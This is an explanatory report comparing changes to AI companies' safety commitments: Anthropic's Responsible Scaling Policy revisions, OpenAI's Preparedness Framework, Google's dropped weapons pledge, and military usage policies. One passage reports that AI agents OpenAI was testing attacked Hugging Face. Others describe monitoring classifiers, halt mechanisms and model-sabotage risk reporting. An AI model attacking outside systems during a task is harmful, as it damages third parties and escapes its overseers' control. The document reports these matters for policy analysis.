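Version 2.2 followed six weeks later and weakened the ASL-3 security standard's protection against insiders stealing models. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and everyone a state had compromised, so it no longer had to stop a skilled engineer who wanted to sell a model. Anthropic argued that ASL-3 mainly addressed the danger of many people getting unguarded access to a model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated its safeguards than through theft. It published a copy with every change marked but called the revision "minor". Anthropic loosened the standard in the same month that it first had to meet it, when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

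### Version 3.0 and the remaining promises to delay

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its whole Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the entire industry should do. The company's own plans include keeping its existing ASL-3 protections. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following such recommendations on its own.

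Anthropic replaced its old promise to pause mostly with promises to publish information. It must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on but describes as "not hard commitments". It must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and why it believes the benefits justify the risks. It could conclude in such a report that the risk across the industry was unacceptably high and still release the model.

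Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving what it calls "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. The second test is met by roughly two years of progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency together normally improve ninefold in a year, so the model would qualify if they improved 81-fold (nine times nine) in one year.

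Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, though the duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic must then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

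Neither promise covers a close race with one careless competitor. If Anthropic, OpenAI and a third company all had highly capable models, and OpenAI's safeguards were excellent but the third company's were poor, Anthropic would have promised no delay, because it would have no lead and not all its competitors would be safe. In a close race, whether the promise applies therefore depends on the least careful competitor. The promises may also not apply when Anthropic lacks the information to tell which situation it is in, which it expects to happen often.

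The old policy also had an exception for rivals' conduct, so what changed is partly the default. As Williams and Freund put it, Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection that it might lower if competitors did not match it. It now starts from a lower level and will raise it if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. This matters when the evidence is poor, because Anthropic would have needed a reason to go ahead under the old policy and now has to stop only if it has evidence for doing so.

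### Revisions since February 2026

Version 3.1, in April, made clear that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. This reassured readers but added no obligation, since a company can pause whether or not its policy says so. The current policy adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the two promises do not cover.

Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power, two weeks after the trust had finally appointed a majority of the board. The trustees can now require an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and the company must brief them regularly. The trustees have gained power over information, but they still cannot block an amendment.

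Anthropic has had the most trouble defining how much AI can contribute to AI research before stricter rules apply. The old policy set a threshold at models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but that "confidently ruling out" a crossing was becoming harder. Two weeks later, Version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one.

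Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it did not use the change to avoid the subject. It has since revised the higher threshold twice. In version 3.4, in July, it specified that progress must actually accelerate to meet the threshold. AI tools that only kept progress steady while other sources of improvement slowed would not trigger it, however much they contributed.

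Anthropic warned investors that it might imminently meet this definition. In November, the evaluation group METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That finding would not be enough under the July wording if METR was comparing actual progress with progress in a world without AI tools. Anthropic itself judges whether it has crossed the threshold, and that judgment determines whether either promise to delay can apply.

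Version 3.4 also cut the guaranteed readership of unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. That still leaves many potential whistleblowers, and other cleared staff receive a version with few redactions.

Measured by how much a reader could learn without comparing the texts, the revisions vary considerably:

| Version | Change | How openly Anthropic made it |
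|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Longer testing interval | Open: explained alongside the missed deadline |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Wider exception for rivals' conduct | Quiet, judging by the change log, which omits it |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Partly open: in the change log but not in the web notice |
| 2.2, May 2025 | More insiders excluded from the security standard | Open: redline and reasons, though labelled minor |
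| 3.0, February 2026 | Promise to pause removed | Partly open: long explanation, but no redline and no plain statement of the removal in the announcement |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Research threshold clarified; freedom to pause stated | Open: redline and reasons |
| 3.2, April 2026 | New powers for the trust | Open: redline and summary |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Mostly open: redline, but little explanation |
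| 3.4, July 2026 | Research threshold narrowed; fewer staff guaranteed unredacted reports | Open: all changes listed, most with reasons |

Anthropic's record-keeping is good overall. Outsiders can check its change log only because it keeps every earlier version of the policy online. But its updates page links to redlines for only four of the first seven revisions, and the three without one include both major rewrites. That omission is understandable, since a redline of a complete rewrite would be nearly unreadable, but it gives readers less help with the biggest changes.

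### The dispute over whether Anthropic broke its word

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had been harder to apply than it expected, because its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge but slower, better studies remained inconclusive. It also said that governments had done little about AI safety. The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, and Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND that described the highest level of security as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

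Anthropic's main argument in the policy itself is that if one developer paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen", which means it removed the promise before competition had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

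Anthropic also wrote that it had always planned the policy as "a living document". Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, writes in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepts that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". He says the biggest change in the new version is the move away from an implied promise to pause.

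Critics complained that Anthropic had made the promise look more binding than it was. Williams and Freund think the company gave that impression and failed to correct it. The complaint is fair, because Anthropic opened two successive versions by calling the policy a public commitment and put the exception in a footnote. Its announcement of version 3.0 does not contain the word "pause". Readers could infer from the phrase "more realistic unilateral commitments" that the company had given something up, but they would need to read the policy or Karnofsky's post to learn what.

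The stronger charge, that Anthropic broke the promise, is harder to support. On the text alone, Anthropic withdrew the promise without breaking it, because it had the power to revise the policy and no public evidence shows that it trained or released a model that the old policy would have required it to hold back. It had also activated ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution when it could not tell whether a model needed them.

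Anthropic's right to amend the policy answers only the legal part of the complaint. A promise to pause is useful only if it still holds when pausing would mean a large loss for the company, and everybody expected that loss to grow as models improved. If the company can withdraw the promise as that point approaches, outsiders cannot rely on it for its one purpose.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but became more favorable. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which Anthropic believed would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to understate how much its own models added to the danger. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, as it did. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better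 than a commitment the company will not follow.

Williams and Freund's argument depends on a prediction that Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause. If there was a fair chance of a pause, the old text was worth keeping, since pausing would have shown the public how seriously a leading company took the danger. They acknowledge this drawback and also worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without publishing anything like the Risk Reports in return.

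They propose some firmer promises that Anthropic could have made with little sacrifice, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals, or board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability. Competition does not explain why the company left these out. Getting the board's approval might take a few days, and no rival would overtake Anthropic in that time.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

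OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revised version has two main thresholds. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous area needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. An internal safety group recommends changes to the framework and OpenAI's leadership decides on them, whereas Anthropic requires a board vote to change its policy.

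In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

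This exception is narrower than the one Anthropic adopted in October 2024, mainly because OpenAI would have to announce that it was using it. OpenAI does not appear to have done so. The clause still lets OpenAI lower its standards in response to a competitor's conduct, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

The framework also calls for a review at least once a year. OpenAI appears to have missed the first one, due by April 2026. It could have held an internal review that led to no changes and not announced it, but there should have been plenty to change, since most of the text still dated from 2023. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four months after the deadline, the company concluded that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building.

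Two events led to that conclusion. Agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, and early evidence indicated that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, as described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. OpenAI paused work on Astra, stopped about two weeks of reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards), and put its largest training run on hold.

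On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the rating, the first time it had rated a model Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. At its highest threshold, then, the framework led OpenAI to slow down and strengthen its safeguards. But it had not prevented the Hugging Face attack. The company had underestimated the model involved, and a rule triggered by a model's capabilities works only if the company estimates those capabilities correctly.

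The rules OpenAI announced in August were stricter than the old ones. Automated classifiers now check every token, the small units of text a model reads and writes, and are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin estimates that this takes about 20% more computing. OpenAI made this monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on its more capable models. Companies sometimes tighten their frameworks as well as weaken them, and a serious accident can make them do so quickly.

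However, OpenAI announced these rules in blog posts, which are easier to abandon than a framework. In late September, the company wrote that it should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, the documents would amount to a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this standard "an aspirational north star" and says the company was still working on a framework to codify its practices.

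By November 18, OpenAI had put more of this into practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes frontier training without live internet access, a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and required reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published the rewritten framework. If it has not, the only formal text is one the company considers out of date, and the stricter rules have no amendment procedure.

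A framework also depends on the staff who apply it, and a company could lose them without changing the framework's text. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI's agreement with California includes the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release, so rewriting the Preparedness Framework would not remove that power. Anthropic's trustees cannot halt the release of an individual model, although its board could.

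### Promises made in a chief executive's essay

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should slow down to give work on preventing risks time to catch up with the models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which followed on November 30, outlines legislation and lists steps that Anthropic had taken on its own. Amodei describes these steps as ones "which we hope to formalize over time".

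Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain a trained model. It had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

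Anthropic's other undertaking is to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. It is adopting the wait "as an experiment" and may lengthen it. The law Amodei has proposed would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Nine months after deleting its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed a model even though no promise required it to. The delay does not fulfil the old promise, which had no time limit and depended on whether the safeguards were good enough. Anthropic chose the length of this delay and continued its other research in the meantime.

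The essay is a weaker legal form than the policy. Changing the policy takes a board vote and an entry in the change log, but Amodei could end the 14-day wait with another post, or let the experiment lapse without saying so. Investors who lost money might sue if he had knowingly lied about what Anthropic was doing, but not if the company openly changed its plans.

Yet the wording is more precise than most of the policy. An outsider could check a period of fourteen days, unlike a "significant lead". Other terms in the sentence are harder to apply, because Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and when training has finished. It also has to separate capabilities research from safety research, although the same experiment can serve both.

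Outsiders immediately asked how anyone would know the training delay was real. After StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would blow the whistle on a pretence that large. Anthropic has also begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access. They may be a better check because they could probably see what the company was training, but it is not clear whether their job includes verifying Amodei's promises.

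In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) modelled the measures for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and estimated that they would slow AI down modestly. In the model, the training delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continued during it, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively.

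Others were much harsher. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85. He supposes that six more generations of models would follow once AI began to improve itself in earnest, so a 14-day wait for each would total 84 days.

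Both calculations assume that Anthropic would keep waiting through every generation, including the last few, when the pressure to skip the wait would be greatest. Amodei has not promised that. If Anthropic wrote the wait into its Responsible Scaling Policy, the board would at least have to consult the trust and vote before dropping it, and Anthropic would have to record the change by the day it took effect.

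## Google's AI Principles and the weapons pledge

Google's promise not to build AI for weapons was only a statement on a website, yet it lasted from June 2018 to February 2025. It outlasted Anthropic's promise to pause, which took a board vote to remove but lasted less than two and a half years. Google dropped the weapons promise without mentioning the removal in its announcement. Less than fifteen months later, the company agreed to let the US military use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

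### The protest over Project Maven

Google was one of the contractors on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to pick out vehicles and other objects in drone footage. In April 2018 about 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". Global News reprinted the letter in *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The employees replied in the letter that the military could easily use it for those tasks once Google had delivered it.

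More than a dozen employees had resigned by the time Asaro, an academic, wrote in support of the protest. Google decided not to renew the contract. On June 7, Pichai published a set of AI Principles, in which Google listed four kinds of application it would not pursue:

1. Technologies that "cause or are likely to cause overall harm".
2. Weapons, and any other technology whose main purpose or use is to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people".
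3. Surveillance technology that collects or uses information in ways "violating internationally accepted norms".
4. Any technology with a purpose that "contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

The pledge was less than the staff had asked for. Pichai left out contractors and the word "ever", and wrote that Google would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The pledge's first item let Google go ahead with a risky technology if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, so it was not really a ban. The second item banned weapons outright, but it covered other technologies only if injury was their main purpose. Google could have argued that software for analyzing drone footage fell outside it, so the pledge might not have ruled out Project Maven.

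### The pledge's legal force

Pichai called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern Google's research and products, but legally they were a blog post. They had no amendment rule, required no one outside Google to consent to a change, and gave no one a right to sue. Pichai had also promised "a willingness to adapt our approach", so Google could say that it had never ruled out changing them.

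A former employee has tried to give the pledge legal consequences through securities law. According to The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026), the employee complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in August 2025 that Google had misled investors by repeating its AI policies in federal filings while breaking them. According to the complaint, someone with an Israeli military email address, allegedly a military contractor, asked Google in July 2024 for help making its Gemini model more reliable at identifying drones, armored vehicles and soldiers in aerial video, and Google's staff made suggestions and ran internal tests.

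Google replied that it had given only standard help-desk information, and that the account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI, which made "any meaningful usage" impossible. The last claim is overstated, because Google's own video-analysis service costs 15 cents a minute after a free allowance, so $150 would pay for nearly 17 hours of footage. Still, a small account and one support ticket are weak evidence that Google set out to supply a weapon. The SEC has not said whether it is investigating.

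In Britain, an engineer has filed an employment claim against Google. He had emailed colleagues about the company's decision to drop the pledge, handed out flyers about its work for Israel and urged colleagues to unionize. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal*, he claims that these actions made him a whistleblower and that Google discriminated against him for believing that nobody should be complicit in war crimes. Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, disputes his account. A tribunal could compensate the engineer, and the SEC could penalize Google for misleading investors, but neither is likely to restore the pledge.

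### The February 2025 revision

On February 4, 2025, Google replaced the principles with a shorter set under three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Its page *Our AI Principles* has no list of applications that Google will not pursue.

| Subject | 2018 text | 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not design or deploy AI for them | Not mentioned |
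| Surveillance | None that violates internationally accepted norms | Not mentioned |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes them | Oversight and due diligence "to align with" them |
| Risk of harm | Go ahead only if benefits substantially outweigh risks | Go ahead where likely benefits substantially outweigh foreseeable risks |

Google therefore kept the part of the old text that relied on its own judgment and removed the two parts that outsiders could most easily have cited against it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, later told staff that the principles "haven't changed", according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), by a research scientist who resigned over the company's military work. Hassabis is right that Google still weighs benefits against risks, but the 2018 text ruled out weapons whatever the benefits.

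Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, announced the revision in Google's *Responsible AI*, a blog post mainly about the company's annual report on the subject. They wrote that Google was "updating" its principles to focus on three tenets, and did not mention the list it had removed. The Washington Post spotted the deletion, according to Engadget's *Google now thinks it's OK to use AI for weapons and surveillance*. The revision was quiet, but anyone who suspected a change could check it. Google left Pichai's 2018 post online with the old list intact and added a line at the top saying that it had updated the principles.

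Hassabis and Manyika explained the update by saying that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and standards bodies had published their own principles. They also cited a global competition for leadership in AI. They thought democracies should lead, and that companies should help them support "national security".

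The last reason could justify building some weapons for a democratic government. It less clearly justifies dropping the promise on surveillance, which covered only surveillance that violated international norms. The growth of general-purpose AI does not explain the deletion either, since the 2018 text already allowed for general-purpose tools. In *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025), Human Rights Watch objected that Google now promised to "align with" human rights without explaining how.

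### Why the pledge lasted until 2025

Staff pressure created the pledge and probably did much to protect it at first. Thousands of employees had shown that they would organize against a military contract, and skilled engineers were hard to replace. The pledge also helped employees afterwards. Human Rights Watch could not tell how closely Google had followed its principles, but pointed out that workers could at least cite them when objecting to a project.

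That pressure weakened over time. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) includes an account from Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Project Maven and shares the journalist's surname. She says that Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the protest, which made it harder to organize, and that layoffs across the industry reduced workers' leverage. In April 2024, Google fired workers after sit-ins over its contract with Israel. A group representing them counted more than 50 firings.

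The pledge also cost Google little money. AI and Faith puts the disputed Pentagon contract at $9 million, while Google took in more than $100 billion a year. Google could still sell cloud computing to governments, and in 2021 it and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract with Israel. The main evidence against this explanation is a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google dropped its bid in 2018, and Turner attributes this to the principles. Google did cite them, but it also said it lacked some of the required certifications, so it is unclear how much money the pledge cost.

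In 2018 the pledge helped Google's reputation by setting it apart from Amazon and Microsoft. By 2025 it offered less benefit, as rivals such as OpenAI had loosened their own limits on military work. The new administration in Washington also wanted closer ties with technology companies, and Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the revision came just weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. Changes in staff leverage, reputation and the drawbacks of keeping the pledge all favoured dropping it, so the timing of the deletion cannot show which mattered most.

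### What Google agreed with the Pentagon

Five months after the revision, Google announced that it had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million (Kelly, 2025, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*). The Pentagon initially committed only about $2 million, according to the contract database HigherGov. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed similar contracts. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the four companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting", based on papers the outlet sued to obtain. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and to teach seminars on "responsible AI". In December 2025, Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its employees.

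On April 27, 2026, Google amended its contract to cover classified work. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that a Google spokesperson confirmed the amendment and said it included access through an API, the interface that lets other software use a model. The full text is secret, but the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reports that a Pentagon official confirmed the amendment includes the "lawful use" language. Anthropic had refused such terms.

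The agreement reportedly states that Google's AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight and control. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Nolan that this gives no contractual guarantee. In a contract, "should not" usually expresses a wish rather than the duty that "shall not" normally creates. The word "lawful" also permits more than it may seem to, because American agencies can legally buy people's data from commercial brokers. Legal experts told Nolan that feeding such data into AI could amount to mass surveillance.

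Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that Google has no veto over how the military uses its models. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. If Gemini refused to help plan a lawful strike, the Pentagon could ask Google to change the setting that caused the refusal. The Intercept found no section on oversight in Google's papers, but it was still waiting for those on classified work, which may contain one.

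Google would have found it difficult to sign this agreement under the 2018 principles, even though it could have argued that injury is not Gemini's principal purpose. It had promised not to deploy AI in weapons, and it could not keep that promise if it had no power to refuse a use and might never learn of it.

Google has still turned down some weapons work since deleting the pledge. In 2026 it stopped bidding for a drone contract, which Turner took as a sign that the company has an ethics review "with teeth", at least on some projects. Reviewers can reject an obvious weapons project, but they have much less to examine when the customer buys a general model and keeps the uses secret.

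### Staff protests in 2026

In April 2026, more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work, and the number of signatories later grew to about a thousand. They argued that refusing was the only way to be sure Google stayed out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, because such uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Google signed the agreement anyway and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that Google never clearly informed staff about the negotiations or the agreement, so many did not know there was anything to protest.

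The 2018 protest had one lasting effect on Google's negotiations. The New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported in March 2026 that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract under staff pressure. Their doubts grew when several Google researchers, including chief scientist Jeff Dean, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, but the agreement still went ahead.

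Protests continued after Google signed, though none is known to have changed the agreement. DeepMind workers in Britain voted to unionize in May, Fortune reported, and in June the world's largest sovereign wealth fund backed a push for more oversight of how governments use Google's AI. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director resigned over the contracts that month. In October the BBC found more DeepMind staff who had resigned or were preparing to (Slashdot, *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*, 2026).

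In 2018 Dean, Hassabis and other DeepMind leaders also personally signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Google could not delete that pledge, but signatories who thought the Pentagon agreement violated it could do little on their own except object or leave. Dean left in August 2026, amid what Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) called a "bruising internal fight over defense contracts". Turner welcomed the departure as consistent with the pledge, but acknowledged that no public information shows the pledge was the reason.

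### DeepMind's search for a stronger promise

Long before Project Maven, DeepMind's founders had sought a firmer commitment than a statement on a web page. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014 on what Turner calls an explicit promise that its AI would never be used for military or weapons purposes.

If the promise was part of the sale contract, Google could not have changed it alone, and the sellers could have sued over a breach. But the terms are not public, and the founders who might have enforced them went to work for Google. The founders could also have agreed to waive the terms. After Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group in 2023, it would have been hard to tell which technology the promise covered. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a July 2026 commentary, calls the Pentagon agreement exactly what the promise was supposed to prevent. No founder is known to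 have tried to enforce the promise, and one of them, Hassabis, helped announce the end of the weapons pledge.

After the sale, Hassabis also tried to separate DeepMind from Google under a semi-independent board, so that Google's commercial interests would not control any AGI DeepMind built. Pichai refused. The founders were in a much weaker position than before the sale, because Google now owned the laboratory and they had little to bargain with except the threat to leave.

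According to Turner, Hassabis then concluded that mutual trust and a seat at the table would work better than a board, which "probably wouldn't do the right thing" in a crisis. The events at OpenAI in November 2023 give this view some support, because the board had the power to dismiss Sam Altman but could not make the dismissal last. Turner replies that an executive at the table faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency and with shares and friendships at stake. The classified agreement supports Turner's argument, since Hassabis had his seat and Google still obtained no binding limit on weapons.

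Turner tried to get a more formal check before Google signed. In a 25-page proposal, he suggested a seven-member body to review sensitive contracts, with two seats for Google's cloud business and a ten-day limit on delays. Management could overrule the body but would have to disclose this in a yearly report to all AI employees. Dissolving the body would require advance notice and disclosure of any unresolved findings. Turner included this requirement so that Google could not weaken the body as quietly as it had weakened the 2018 principles. Hassabis referred the proposal to two senior policy staff, and Turner never received their assessment. Under those rules, Google could still have signed the April agreement, but if the body had objected, the company would have had to tell its AI staff within a year.

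## Usage policies and military contracts

Google signed a contract that gives it no veto over how the US military uses its models. Anthropic had tried to keep two limits on military use in its contracts, and the Pentagon responded with sanctions that Anthropic is still fighting in court. Both limits came from a usage policy, which a company can normally rewrite whenever it likes.

### Rules for the customer

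Customers usually accept a usage policy along with the terms of service, and a customer who breaks it can lose access. The company promises very little in return. Suppose a policy bans using a model to select military targets, and a drone manufacturer subscribes. The company can delete the ban, exempt the manufacturer, or do nothing when it learns that the manufacturer is breaking the ban. It doesn't have to explain its decision to anyone unless it has misled people about its conduct.

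If the company and the customer write a usage rule into a signed contract that neither can alter alone, the company can no longer change the customer's obligations by editing a web page, and the customer cannot remove a limit it dislikes. This protects the public less than it might seem to, because a limit on the customer exists for the company's benefit. The company can therefore usually waive it, and few customers would refuse more freedom. The two sides can also amend the contract without publishing the change.

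Governments routinely buy AI with limits on its use, as the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). When an American agency buys a model as an ordinary commercial product, the seller's standard terms, including its usage policy, are the starting point. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI were a more flexible type, whose terms are whatever the parties negotiate.

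### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" among its examples. The new version banned using the service to "harm yourself or others" and listed "develop or use weapons" as an example, but it did not mention the military or warfare.

Journalists found the deletion within two days and reported it in The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* reported that OpenAI's change log described the update only as a revision "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". A reader of the log would not have learned that OpenAI had removed a ban.

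OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first explained the change by saying the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. Felix later added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A spokesperson told Army Technology that it had been unclear whether the old policy's word "military" ruled out such work.

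The second explanation is more convincing. "Military and warfare" was already easy to remember, and the new text was less clear about whether all military use was banned, which was the point that mattered most to the Pentagon. Felix would not say whether the ban on harming others covered all military use. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military AI, told The Intercept that the narrower wording could let OpenAI support military operations as long as it did not help develop weapons. Software that schedules deliveries of artillery shells, for example, would have fallen under the old ban but arguably not the new one.

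OpenAI may never have enforced the ban. In 2023 it would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce it, and by January 2024 some US military personnel seemed to be using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork. Deleting the ban may have affected OpenAI's ability to sign military contracts more than it affected how military personnel used ChatGPT.

Meta loosened its rule by granting an exception. Its policy for Llama, a family of models that anyone could download, banned military and warfare uses. In November 2024 the company announced that US defence and national security agencies and their contractors could use the models anyway. The ban remained in the policy for everyone else. A reader who checked only the policy would have missed the change.

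### Anthropic's two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's model, in 2024. Anthropic wrote a looser usage policy for the Pentagon than for the public. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and even offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But it always prohibited two uses:

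1. Mass surveillance of Americans.
2. Lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system attacks people without a human making the decision.

Most of this work reached the Pentagon through other companies, which agreed to the policy when they put Claude on their platforms. One is the data company Palantir, whose Maven Smart System grew out of the project that Google left after its employees protested. According to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026), Claude runs on classified networks through that system and reportedly proposed targets for American strikes on Iran. Proposing targets would not necessarily break the rule on autonomous warfare, because a person may still decide whether to strike.

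Anthropic could not have checked whether the Pentagon was following the restrictions on Claude's use, which the court called "a purely contractual limit". Once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or switch it off. If an agency had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would have found out only if somebody told it.

### The ultimatum and the sanctions

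In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing using Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts within 180 days, and to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

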